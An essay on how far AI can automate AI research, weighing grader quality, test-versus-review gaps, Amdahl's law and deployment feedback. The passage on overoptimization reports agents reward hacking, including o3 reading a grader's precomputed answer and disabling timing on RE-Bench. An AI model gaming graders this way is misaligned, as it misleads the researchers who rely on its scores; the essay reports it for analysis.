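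*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers. Other researchers had reported that several of them were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but some of that advantage came from comparing them with poorly tuned versions of AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting a single setting in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. With every optimizer carefully tuned, the best ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, and only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Rankings could also change late in training, so a researcher who stopped early to save compute might have picked the wrong optimizer.

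*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), by contrast, reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters for three optimizers of the same family, provided that researchers adjust the settings correctly as the model grows. With a less suitable adjustment rule for one of the three, the speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Fading gains may therefore reflect the tuning more than the optimizer, although the two studies also differed in other ways, such as how much data the models processed per step. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so a laboratory planning a far larger run would still have to extrapolate.

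*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models learn better when their parameters start with smaller values. The change lowered the loss by about 0.05 for a model with 0.1 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 at 1.5 billion. The researchers traced the shrinking benefit to two parts of the model's architecture that suppressed the effect, and the gain returned when they removed both obstacles. Most people would have dropped the idea after seeing the 1.5-billion result, and so would a rule that discards every idea whose benefit shrinks with model size.

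Anthropic met the same difficulty with research by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A method's score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that it recovered. The models were small enough for each fine-tuning run to take less than two hours. The agents recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000, while two researchers who spent seven days tuning existing methods recovered 23%. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied the method badly, in which case the test didn't settle whether the idea was good.

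A model's character is hard to check because it is hard to decide what to measure. Character includes how honest a model is, whether it flatters its users, and how it responds to requests for help with something harmful. Laboratories can count some failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* mentions benchmarks and automated auditing tools, such as Petri, that quantify deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). But any score for sycophancy depends on somebody's view of when a model should contradict its user, and people disagree about that. A model could also pass every audit and still be untrustworthy in ways nobody thought to test.

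### What researchers said their work consists of

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024, for Epoch AI) reports on interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. They described a loop of forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, with frequent interruptions when something broke. Six said that planning and choosing hypotheses were extremely important, but these took far less dedicated time than engineering and debugging. One participant guessed that debugging took about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the first failure.

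Many of the hours therefore went to the work that was easiest to check, but whether that work was worth doing depended on the part of the research that was hardest to check. One participant said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too.

All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to implement whole experiments from a description in plain language, and thought this might take over at least half of their own work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of these called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. The optimists were closer on coding. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reports in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that AI already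 performs very well on large software projects with tests that are reliable and easy to run.

The interviews also show why checking code is not the same as checking research. Suppose an agent tries a method from a published paper and reports that it failed. One participant asked whether you should conclude that the method doesn't work or that the agent made a mistake. Another said it would be most useful to fix bugs that produce no error message, where the code runs but the results are mathematically wrong. Such a bug can make a wrong result look like a discovery. The same participant thought that researchers doing something new need to write the code themselves, because writing it is how they notice the decisions they might later have to question.

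Eight interviews are too few to establish how researchers across the field divide their time, and the participants were estimating from memory. But they largely agreed about which tasks were hard for AI, even when they disagreed about when AI would be able to do them.

### Code that passes the tests

Even for ordinary code, automatic tests measure only part of what people want. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic scoring with human review of the same work. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed all the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

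METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the project's tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one lacked core functionality that the project's tests didn't check. METR estimated that submissions that passed would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole task. Submissions that failed had testing, documentation and formatting problems at roughly the same rate, so in this small sample the test result was of little use for predicting those problems.

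METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) repeated the study on a larger scale. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing which were which. The AI-written changes came from five models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that uses tests to grade solutions.

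The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Expert review is clearly noisy, since the maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that experts had previously accepted. But on average they rated those changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR repeated the comparison, counting any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there, and found a similar gap, so noise in the final decision doesn't explain it.

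The gap may be fairly easy to close. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. If the slower scenario is right, qualities that tests miss should improve more slowly than test scores. METR found that the rate of acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but this evidence is weak because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

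### Attempts too poor to score

Some research tasks look impossible to check mainly because AI is still bad at them. In August 2026, a researcher published a test of whether 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper that proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. In the experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels from an image of a digit, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. After six pixels, a small neural network picks the winner.

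The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 strayed from the task soon after starting. GPT-4 Turbo often left placeholders for the difficult parts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with its opponent. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

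The ability seems to appear suddenly with GPT-5 if you count only complete successes, but models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The early attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have had little basis for ranking them, and training on the task would have looked hopeless. Once models could complete some of the parts, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. The last property on Wei's list, the ability to rank solutions by degree, therefore depended in this case on the models as well as the task.

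The result is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is making no progress on a task when they rest only on its output still being unusable. It doesn't show that every kind of research will become checkable. The test used one task with a published answer, and the researcher could list the requirements because the correct experiment was already known. Nobody can write such a list for an untried research direction.

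### Why the line moves

People can make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of test cases for a program. Once these exist, each new attempt can be checked quickly. AI can now do some of this preparation itself. Redwood Research attributes AI's strong performance on large software tasks partly to its ability to write a test suite and then spend a huge amount of time improving its solution against those tests. This works best when a good test suite is fairly easy to write and each failure shows what to fix next.

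Better theory can also reduce the computation needed to check a result. If a rule for adjusting an optimizer's settings reliably works across model sizes, a laboratory can trust small experiments without repeating them at large scale. Language models might also make subjective work easier to check. METR suggests that if they learn to judge qualities such as documentation well enough to provide a useful training signal, the gap between test scores and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

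Work that could once be checked can also come to need judgment. When most submissions pass a test, it no longer separates good work from bad, and reviewers have to look for whatever the test leaves out. Each generation of models also raises again the question of whether results hold at larger scale. A laboratory can now cheaply check what happens at a billion parameters, but its next important decision is about a model larger than any it has trained.

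## What happens if only the checkable part is automated?

Suppose AI takes over every part of research that a grader can score well, and people keep the rest. If Owen's interviews are a fair guide, AI would then do the work that now takes up most of researchers' hours. But research might not go many times faster, because the remaining work would take as long as before unless the laboratory found a way to need less of it.

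### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that a faster component helps a computer only during the share of the time that a program uses it. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days. AI can now do 80 days of that work 100 times faster, but the other 20 days, spent deciding what to try and what the results mean, don't change. The 80 days shrink to 0.8, so the whole project takes 20.8 days, which is 4.8 times faster.

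| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When 80% of the work is automated, making that part instantaneous instead of 100 times faster adds almost nothing to the overall speed-up. Automating another 15% of the work more than triples it. A laboratory that already has very fast coders therefore gains far more from widening the range of tasks they can do than from making them faster.

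Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, used Amdahl's law to criticize AI 2027 in his April 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He imagined AI that is vastly superhuman at 150 research activities and moderately superhuman at 40 more, but little better than people at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the workload, progress can speed up at most 100-fold. AI 2027 projects speedups of 250-fold and 2,000-fold for its last two milestones.

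Commenters pointed out to Newman that an AI with only human skill at the ten activities could still do them 30 times faster than a person, which raises the cap to 3,000. One of the forecasters commented under Newman's essay that their analysis already accounts for such bottlenecks, though he called it very uncertain. Newman then conceded, in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, that he had misread what AI 2027 means by a superhuman AI researcher. He still found the very high speed-ups hard to accept, but acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

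The objection is weak against the later milestones, where AI does the whole job by definition. It is stronger against the superhuman coder, which leaves the choice of experiments to people. If coding runs 100 times faster, a multiplier of 5 corresponds to automating about 81% of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland based their 5 on better use of chips, not on the share of hours automated, but someone who thinks only half of research is checkable should expect a multiplier closer to 2.

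### Changing the recipe

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but researchers can change it. For example, a team that meets to decide which of five experiments to code could skip the meeting and code all five if coding took almost no effort.

This makes p hard to estimate. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay from August 2026, argues that every published estimate of the human share comes from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none measures the minimum human share the work requires.

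A laboratory can also move people from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The economist Benjamin Jones models this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where a parameter θ sets how much one slow task holds back the others. At θ = −1, tasks combine as they do in Amdahl's law, but the laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it wherever it helps most, which squares the maximum speed-up. If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 5. If everyone who did that work then moves to the remaining 20%, each remaining task has five times the staff, and the speed-up is 25.

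In Jones's example, machines start with a third of the research budget. If infinitely productive machines took over 90% of the human tasks, progress could be up to 225 times faster. If they took over 25%, it could be at most 4 times faster. Without the shift in spending, these limits would be 15 and 2 times. Progress can't become ten times faster until AI does about half of the human tasks, however good it is at them. Jones cites estimates of θ across hundreds of fields, with a median of about −1, but they come from variation in human teams, not machines.

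These limits are generous in two ways. They assume that the work machines already do, which in an AI laboratory includes running experiments, also takes no time. And they assume that five people can make a set of judgments five times as fast as one person. That may be true of reviewing many results, but it's doubtful for deciding which model to train next.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a more pessimistic model. It assumes that a task consists of many small decisions and that a fixed share of them are new to the AI, so people have to handle them. Human effort then grows in proportion to the size of the task, however small that share is, and stops growing only when the share reaches zero. The conclusion depends on the share staying fixed, which people who expect laboratories to reorganise deny.

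### Fast, cheap and ordinary

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that AI might greatly speed up research without having much taste, by doing fairly banal things extremely fast and cheaply. He thinks such systems could make OpenAI's researchers at least as productive as if they all worked ten times faster. This estimate covers only labour, and he treats the effect of limited compute as a separate question. Even for this work, the AI would need to be roughly as good an engineer as the people AI companies usually hire.

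His main reason is that most of the labour in AI research is engineering. People with relevant experience tell him that taste matters somewhat but is fairly common, and that fast execution matters about as much. AI companies seem to want good engineers about as much as they want research scientists. Besides running more small experiments, fast engineers can make each experiment use less compute and shorten the wait between a result and the next attempt. If they are passable at choosing the next step, they don't have to ask a person each time.

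Greenblatt also estimated that fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each generating text a quarter of the time, would have cost about $400,000 a year at then-current prices. That is comparable to one researcher's pay.

A critic in the same discussion replied that senior researchers still have to decide which ideas deserve a serious commitment. They think and talk at human speed, and faster engineering helps them only by delivering results sooner. The critic found a doubling of labour productivity believable, but not a tenfold gain. Neither side had measured what share of the labour these decisions take up, which by Amdahl's law would be about half for a doubling and at most a tenth for a tenfold gain.

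Daniel Paleka argues similarly in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*. He agrees that nobody really knows how to train taste, but argues that laboratories can train AI on the chores that keep researchers waiting, such as turning rough instructions into code, launching runs, fixing small deployment failures, finding suspicious logic, and flagging experiments that go wrong. Laboratories can train a model on these tasks with usable graders, or record their own researchers at work and train it to imitate them. People would still choose the experiments, but they would get their results sooner.

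A laboratory could therefore speed up its research while its models fail every test of independent research. The word "nothing" in Paleka's title is too strong, since failing those tests rules out the fastest route, in which AI needs no human direction. He also doesn't estimate the size of the gain, which depends largely on whether researchers are mostly waiting for code or for chips.

### What extra labour cannot replace

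Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, and one in twenty of an agent's. With unlimited chips, the agent can compensate by testing four times as many ideas. But if there are only enough chips for 100 experiments a month, the researcher finds 20 improvements and the agent finds 5, no matter how fast the agent writes code.

To catch up, the agent has to run each experiment with a quarter of the resources. Kokotajlo and Lifland's ranges for the gains from smaller experiments, less waste and richer designs multiply to between 1.6 and 6, so fast execution might make up for this much weakness in taste or fall well short.

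Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. The higher the elasticity, the more a laboratory can do with extra labour alone. A standard formula is

research effort = (½ L^k + ½ C^k)^(1/k), with k = 1 − 1/elasticity

where L is labour and C is experiment compute, both set to 1 at the start. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.) Now multiply labour by 900 and leave compute alone. With an elasticity of 0.5, research goes only twice as fast, and even infinite labour would add almost nothing more. With 0.8, it goes about 8 times as fast, with a limit of 16. With 1, it goes 30 times as fast and has no limit. Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate the real elasticity was inconclusive, so the data don't rule out any of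 these answers.

The figure of 900 comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers imagined each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed. The copies had their own chips, and compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

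| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall progress | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 years; 30 in 10 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months | More than from fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | "Massively speeds things up" |
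| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 15% to 20% |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. Their estimates of the gain from smaller experiments, in the last column, range from 5% to tenfold. If small experiments can replace large ones, labour can replace much of the compute. One researcher warned that some techniques work only at scale. In the researcher's example, training on human feedback improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have dropped it.

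Four of five people from Forethought's own networks expected progress to go no more than ten times faster if AI copies replaced staff and had all their judgment. That scenario is more generous than automating only the checkable part. Five people can't settle the matter, and these five probably lean towards expecting fast progress. They also weren't considering AI with better judgment than their colleagues, which AI 2027's larger multipliers require.

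### How many researchers can work at once?

A laboratory with 900 times the labour also has to find useful work for it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) starts from a difference between research and ordinary production. A second factory can produce more of the same goods, but a second research team adds almost nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first.

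Growth models usually include diminishing returns to researchers, but in them enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same problem, since each step of a training run has to wait for the one before. More chips allow more runs side by side but don't make any single run shorter. The researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid duplicating one another's work.

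Better tools for dividing and coordinating work let a laboratory use more researchers at once. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. He expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces people, because copies can share code, logs and context without years of training. But copies also share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

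The outcome depends on how fast these tools improve. If they improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still applies. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve just enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

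Nobody has measured which case holds. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, for a fixed period and finding the point where extra agents mostly repeat work. His argument is about the limits of adding more agents, not of making them better, so it counts most against the hope that a laboratory could make up for weak research taste by running more of them.

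### When code outruns review

Ordinary software companies already show what happens when one stage of work takes much less effort than the next. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

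Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. More people were also contributing, so total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The load per reviewer about doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

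Human review did become the bottleneck, but the company mostly bypassed it, so both sides of the argument about Amdahl's law can find support here. The company undid changes at the same rate as before, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, so this company may have accepted work that a careful reviewer would have sent back.

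The doubling also overstates AI's effect. In the study's main estimate, which compares developers within the same month, AI increased output 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% figure was not statistically significant and both methods probably understate a benefit that grows with use. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled after roughly nine months of use.

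Companies disagree about how much human review of code to keep. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains, while others want people involved at every step. The software company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond review to finished products. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved bundles of code changes) than their matches and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

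The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%. A release may also contain more new features than before, in which case counting releases misses some of the gain.

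Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. That makes the bottleneck tighter than in Amdahl's law, which corresponds to 0.5. If the two inputs start out equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 means that unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26% with human effort there unchanged. The estimate describes companies that had not yet reorganised much, so it is weak evidence of how little human effort they could manage with.

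### Software companies and AI laboratories

Some of the obstacles in these studies matter less to an AI laboratory. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in online stores but no increase in total use, whereas an internal tool can speed up a laboratory's research without being adopted by customers. Much experimental code is also short-lived, so poor documentation does less harm. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and laboratories presumably have more new code than most companies. Anthropic's staff report fourfold productivity, which is well above either study's results but rests on their own judgment.

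Other obstacles are worse in AI research than at a software company. Researchers may have to wait days for chips to find out whether an idea works. A silent bug in an experiment can also produce a convincing false result, with no users to complain as they would about broken software. If a laboratory cut back human review as far as this company did, it might not notice a mistake until it had built a large training run on it.

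*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (Paleka, 2025) argues that AI laboratories have more control over their own speed than most companies do, because they know where their work gets stuck and can train models for exactly those tasks. Each improvement then helps them make the next. But Paleka also thinks laboratories have been doing this for years, so he expects automation of AI research to advance more steadily than automation elsewhere, with few easy gains left. Training a model for a task also requires a way to score its attempts, and it is much easier to tell whether a deployment failed than whether an experiment was a bad choice.

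## Why can AI learn fastest where a grader exists?

A laboratory can use a grader for search or for training. In search, a model makes many attempts and the laboratory keeps the one with the best score. In training, the laboratory uses the scores to update the model, so its later attempts are better on average. A poor grader limits both, and a short calculation shows how much it limits search.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

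Suppose a model proposes n research ideas, a grader scores them, and the laboratory pursues only the one with the highest score. Measure scores and true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ. With ρ = 1 the grader ranks ideas perfectly, and with ρ = 0 it might as well pick at random. An idea with score s has an expected quality of ρ × s, because part of any high score is luck. For the winning idea, this gives

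expected quality = ρ × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. M(n) is about 2.5 for 100 ideas and 3.9 for 10,000, and it grows more and more slowly after that.

| Ideas generated | Good grader (ρ = 0.9) | Poor grader (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

With the poor grader, going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the gain by only about 0.4 standard deviations. The laboratory would need roughly 20 trillion ideas to match what the good grader gets from 100. Doubling ρ from 0.3 to 0.6, by contrast, doubles the gain. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour but weak judgment about ideas therefore gains little from generating more of them.

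A laboratory may gain a lot from grading its ideas more accurately. If grading errors are random and independent, it can score each idea several times and average the results. About 43 independent scores per idea would raise ρ, the correlation between score and true quality, from 0.3 to 0.9. Scoring 100 ideas 43 times each, for a total of 4,300 scores, would therefore achieve far more than scoring 10,000 ideas once each. But if a reviewer always prefers fashionable topics, averaging repeated scores from that reviewer would not remove the bias.

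The difference between random and systematic errors matters even more in training. Reinforcement learning averages over a huge number of attempts, so random errors largely cancel and mostly just require more computation, but the model learns the systematic ones. Training also needs some attempts to score better than others. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and makes 16 tries at a time, about 98% of those batches contain no success to reinforce.

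### When a higher score means worse work

The calculation so far assumes that work with a higher score is better on average, however high the score. But real graders have loopholes. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a bug that always gives it the top score, though its quality is three standard deviations below average. For all other attempts, the grader is good, with ρ = 0.9.

| Attempts | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected quality without the loophole | Expected quality with it |
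|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.9 | −0.8 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 3.5 | −3.0 |

A little search helps almost as much as before. But a laboratory that makes 1,000 attempts would do better to pick one at random than to pick the one with the highest score.

Researchers call this overoptimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a neural network that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. Then they optimized a language model against the smaller ones, by search and by reinforcement learning, and watched both scores. The score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose, levelled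 off and then often fell. For search, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimized outputs have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants for each grader. This β is unrelated to the β in the growth law. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The peak was later and higher for larger reward models, so a better grader lets a laboratory optimize harder before quality falls. However, the large model was only a substitute for people, and these systems were small by today's standards.

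Newer models can find loopholes deliberately. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that reward hacked, meaning they scored well in ways the designers had not intended. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, the benchmark of AI research tasks. In one task, where the goal was to make a kernel faster, o3 searched the program's memory for the answer the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing. On a larger set of general software tasks, METR found reward hacking in fewer than 1% of runs. One likely reason is that agents could read the scoring code in RE-Bench.

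Laboratories can close loopholes, hide the scoring code or stop training early. Each of these requires someone to notice that the score no longer reflects quality, which takes a second, more reliable grader. An engineer can easily check a kernel by running it. For a choice of research direction, the more reliable grader is the outcome of the research, which may be a year away.

### Reed's argument

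Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research. He uses the lack of good graders to argue against the last step of AI 2027, in which superintelligence in every other field quickly follows. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. As evidence, he points to how uneven AI's abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were nowhere near able to practise law, and they still lost at tic-tac-toe. He also points to how laboratories improve their models. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, says that each one comes from an engineer spending a week fixing a single observed failure. If training on one task reliably improved many others, Reed would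 expect less of this piecemeal work. This is suggestive, but a laboratory might pay for that week of work even if skills transferred fairly well, because training directly on a valuable task works better.

Reed then claims that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks. The internet is full of writing about running a company or negotiating a treaty, but has few records of each decision people made while doing so and its results. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games of chess. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

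Reed argues that even an enormous gain in data efficiency would not help future models with tasks for which the amount of relevant data is zero. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI is in this position for most tasks. "Zero" is an overstatement, since most professions leave some records, which firms can sell or share. But his point holds for work where the decisive steps happen in conversation or in someone's head.

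He also doesn't think laboratories can simulate the missing practice, because automated researchers in a data centre would have to judge from a test whether their new algorithm had made the next model a better politician or manager. He cites the gap between automatic tests and maintainers' reviews, and says test scores can rise without maintainers accepting a larger share of the code. METR's results support a weaker claim, since the acceptance rate also rose, but more slowly than test scores.

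Reed's other objection to simulation comes from economics, and he associates it with Friedrich Hayek. How customers will respond to a new product depends on preferences they reveal only when someone offers it to them. A simulator can't reproduce this information, however intelligent it is, because the information doesn't exist yet. His example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within about five minutes of play his plans have no predictive value.

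He concludes that AI will get the practice it needs only by working throughout the economy, or in parts of the economy that laboratories rebuild themselves. Either would take time and a lot of money, so superintelligence would arrive field by field as feedback came in.

He does not estimate how much time, and the amount surely differs between fields. A company with millions of users can find out within days whether they prefer a new version of its assistant, but a clinical trial takes years no matter who designed the drug. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect long delays in medicine and politics than in office work, where a large deployment could produce feedback quickly.

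Reed is also too quick to dismiss continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. People often become competent in unfamiliar professions within months or years. If automated researchers gave AI this ability, it would need much less practice in each field. Reed doubts that they could, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning algorithms. But a laboratory could keep whole games, programming languages or scientific data sets out of training and measure how fast a model learns each one from scratch. Success there wouldn't guarantee success in politics, but it would be a much better test than the one Reed has in mind.

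### Patel's version

Dwarkesh Patel gives deployment a similar role, but he expects it to speed up progress. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that the biggest weakness of current models is that they don't improve with experience as an employee does. Once they can, copies of one model will work in many different jobs and pool what they learn, so the model could in effect learn every job in the economy at once. Patel calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, and Reed cites it as a version of his own view.

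Reed also quotes Patel's observation that the laboratories are spending money to build many skills into their models one at a time, as if they expect the models to generalize poorly.

The short timeline in Patel's 2026 essay about mathematics is compatible with this argument if models can learn quickly from deployment. So Patel and Reed could agree that models need feedback from real work and still disagree about whether learning from it takes a few months or decades.

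### Do skills learned on checkable tasks transfer?

The most direct reply to Reed is that models need not practise every task. A person who has learned to reason carefully about mathematics may also reason better about contracts. Reed says he has seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning produces this kind of transfer.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on checkable tasks improves a model's other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Imitating worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning improved it on other tasks too. But most of those other tasks, such as scientific questions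 and coding, also had answers that a program could mark, so the result supports transfer between checkable tasks more than transfer to tasks that require judgment.

A similar caution applies to the mathematical olympiad. *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a summary from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, credits the team's success to general-purpose reinforcement learning and presents it as progress on tasks that are hard to verify. Three researchers did the final work in two months without building a specialized system for mathematics, which suggests the methods are general. Olympiad proofs are hard for a program to mark, but experts largely agree on which ones are right, and they agree less about which research projects are promising.

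### Extending the grader

Laboratories can also try to grade more kinds of work, for example by breaking a vague quality into specific points and having another model mark each one. A medical answer might earn points for naming the likely cause, mentioning a dangerous alternative and saying when to see a doctor. Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics as training rewards in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best method scored around 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on the judge's overall rating of each answer.

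This shows that a list of criteria can be a better training signal than a general impression. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model judge, so it shares some of the training's weaknesses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a laboratory optimizes hard against a grader, nearly all the attempts it keeps come from the top of the range, so the grader must be able to tell excellent answers from very good ones. A rubric that separates competent research proposals from bad ones could stop being useful once the model becomes competent.

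Old experiments offer a more promising way to teach models research judgment. Most ideas eventually produce a result, and a laboratory has years of records of what its researchers tried and what happened. It can hide the results, ask a model to predict them and score the predictions within seconds, because the slow work of running the experiments is already done.

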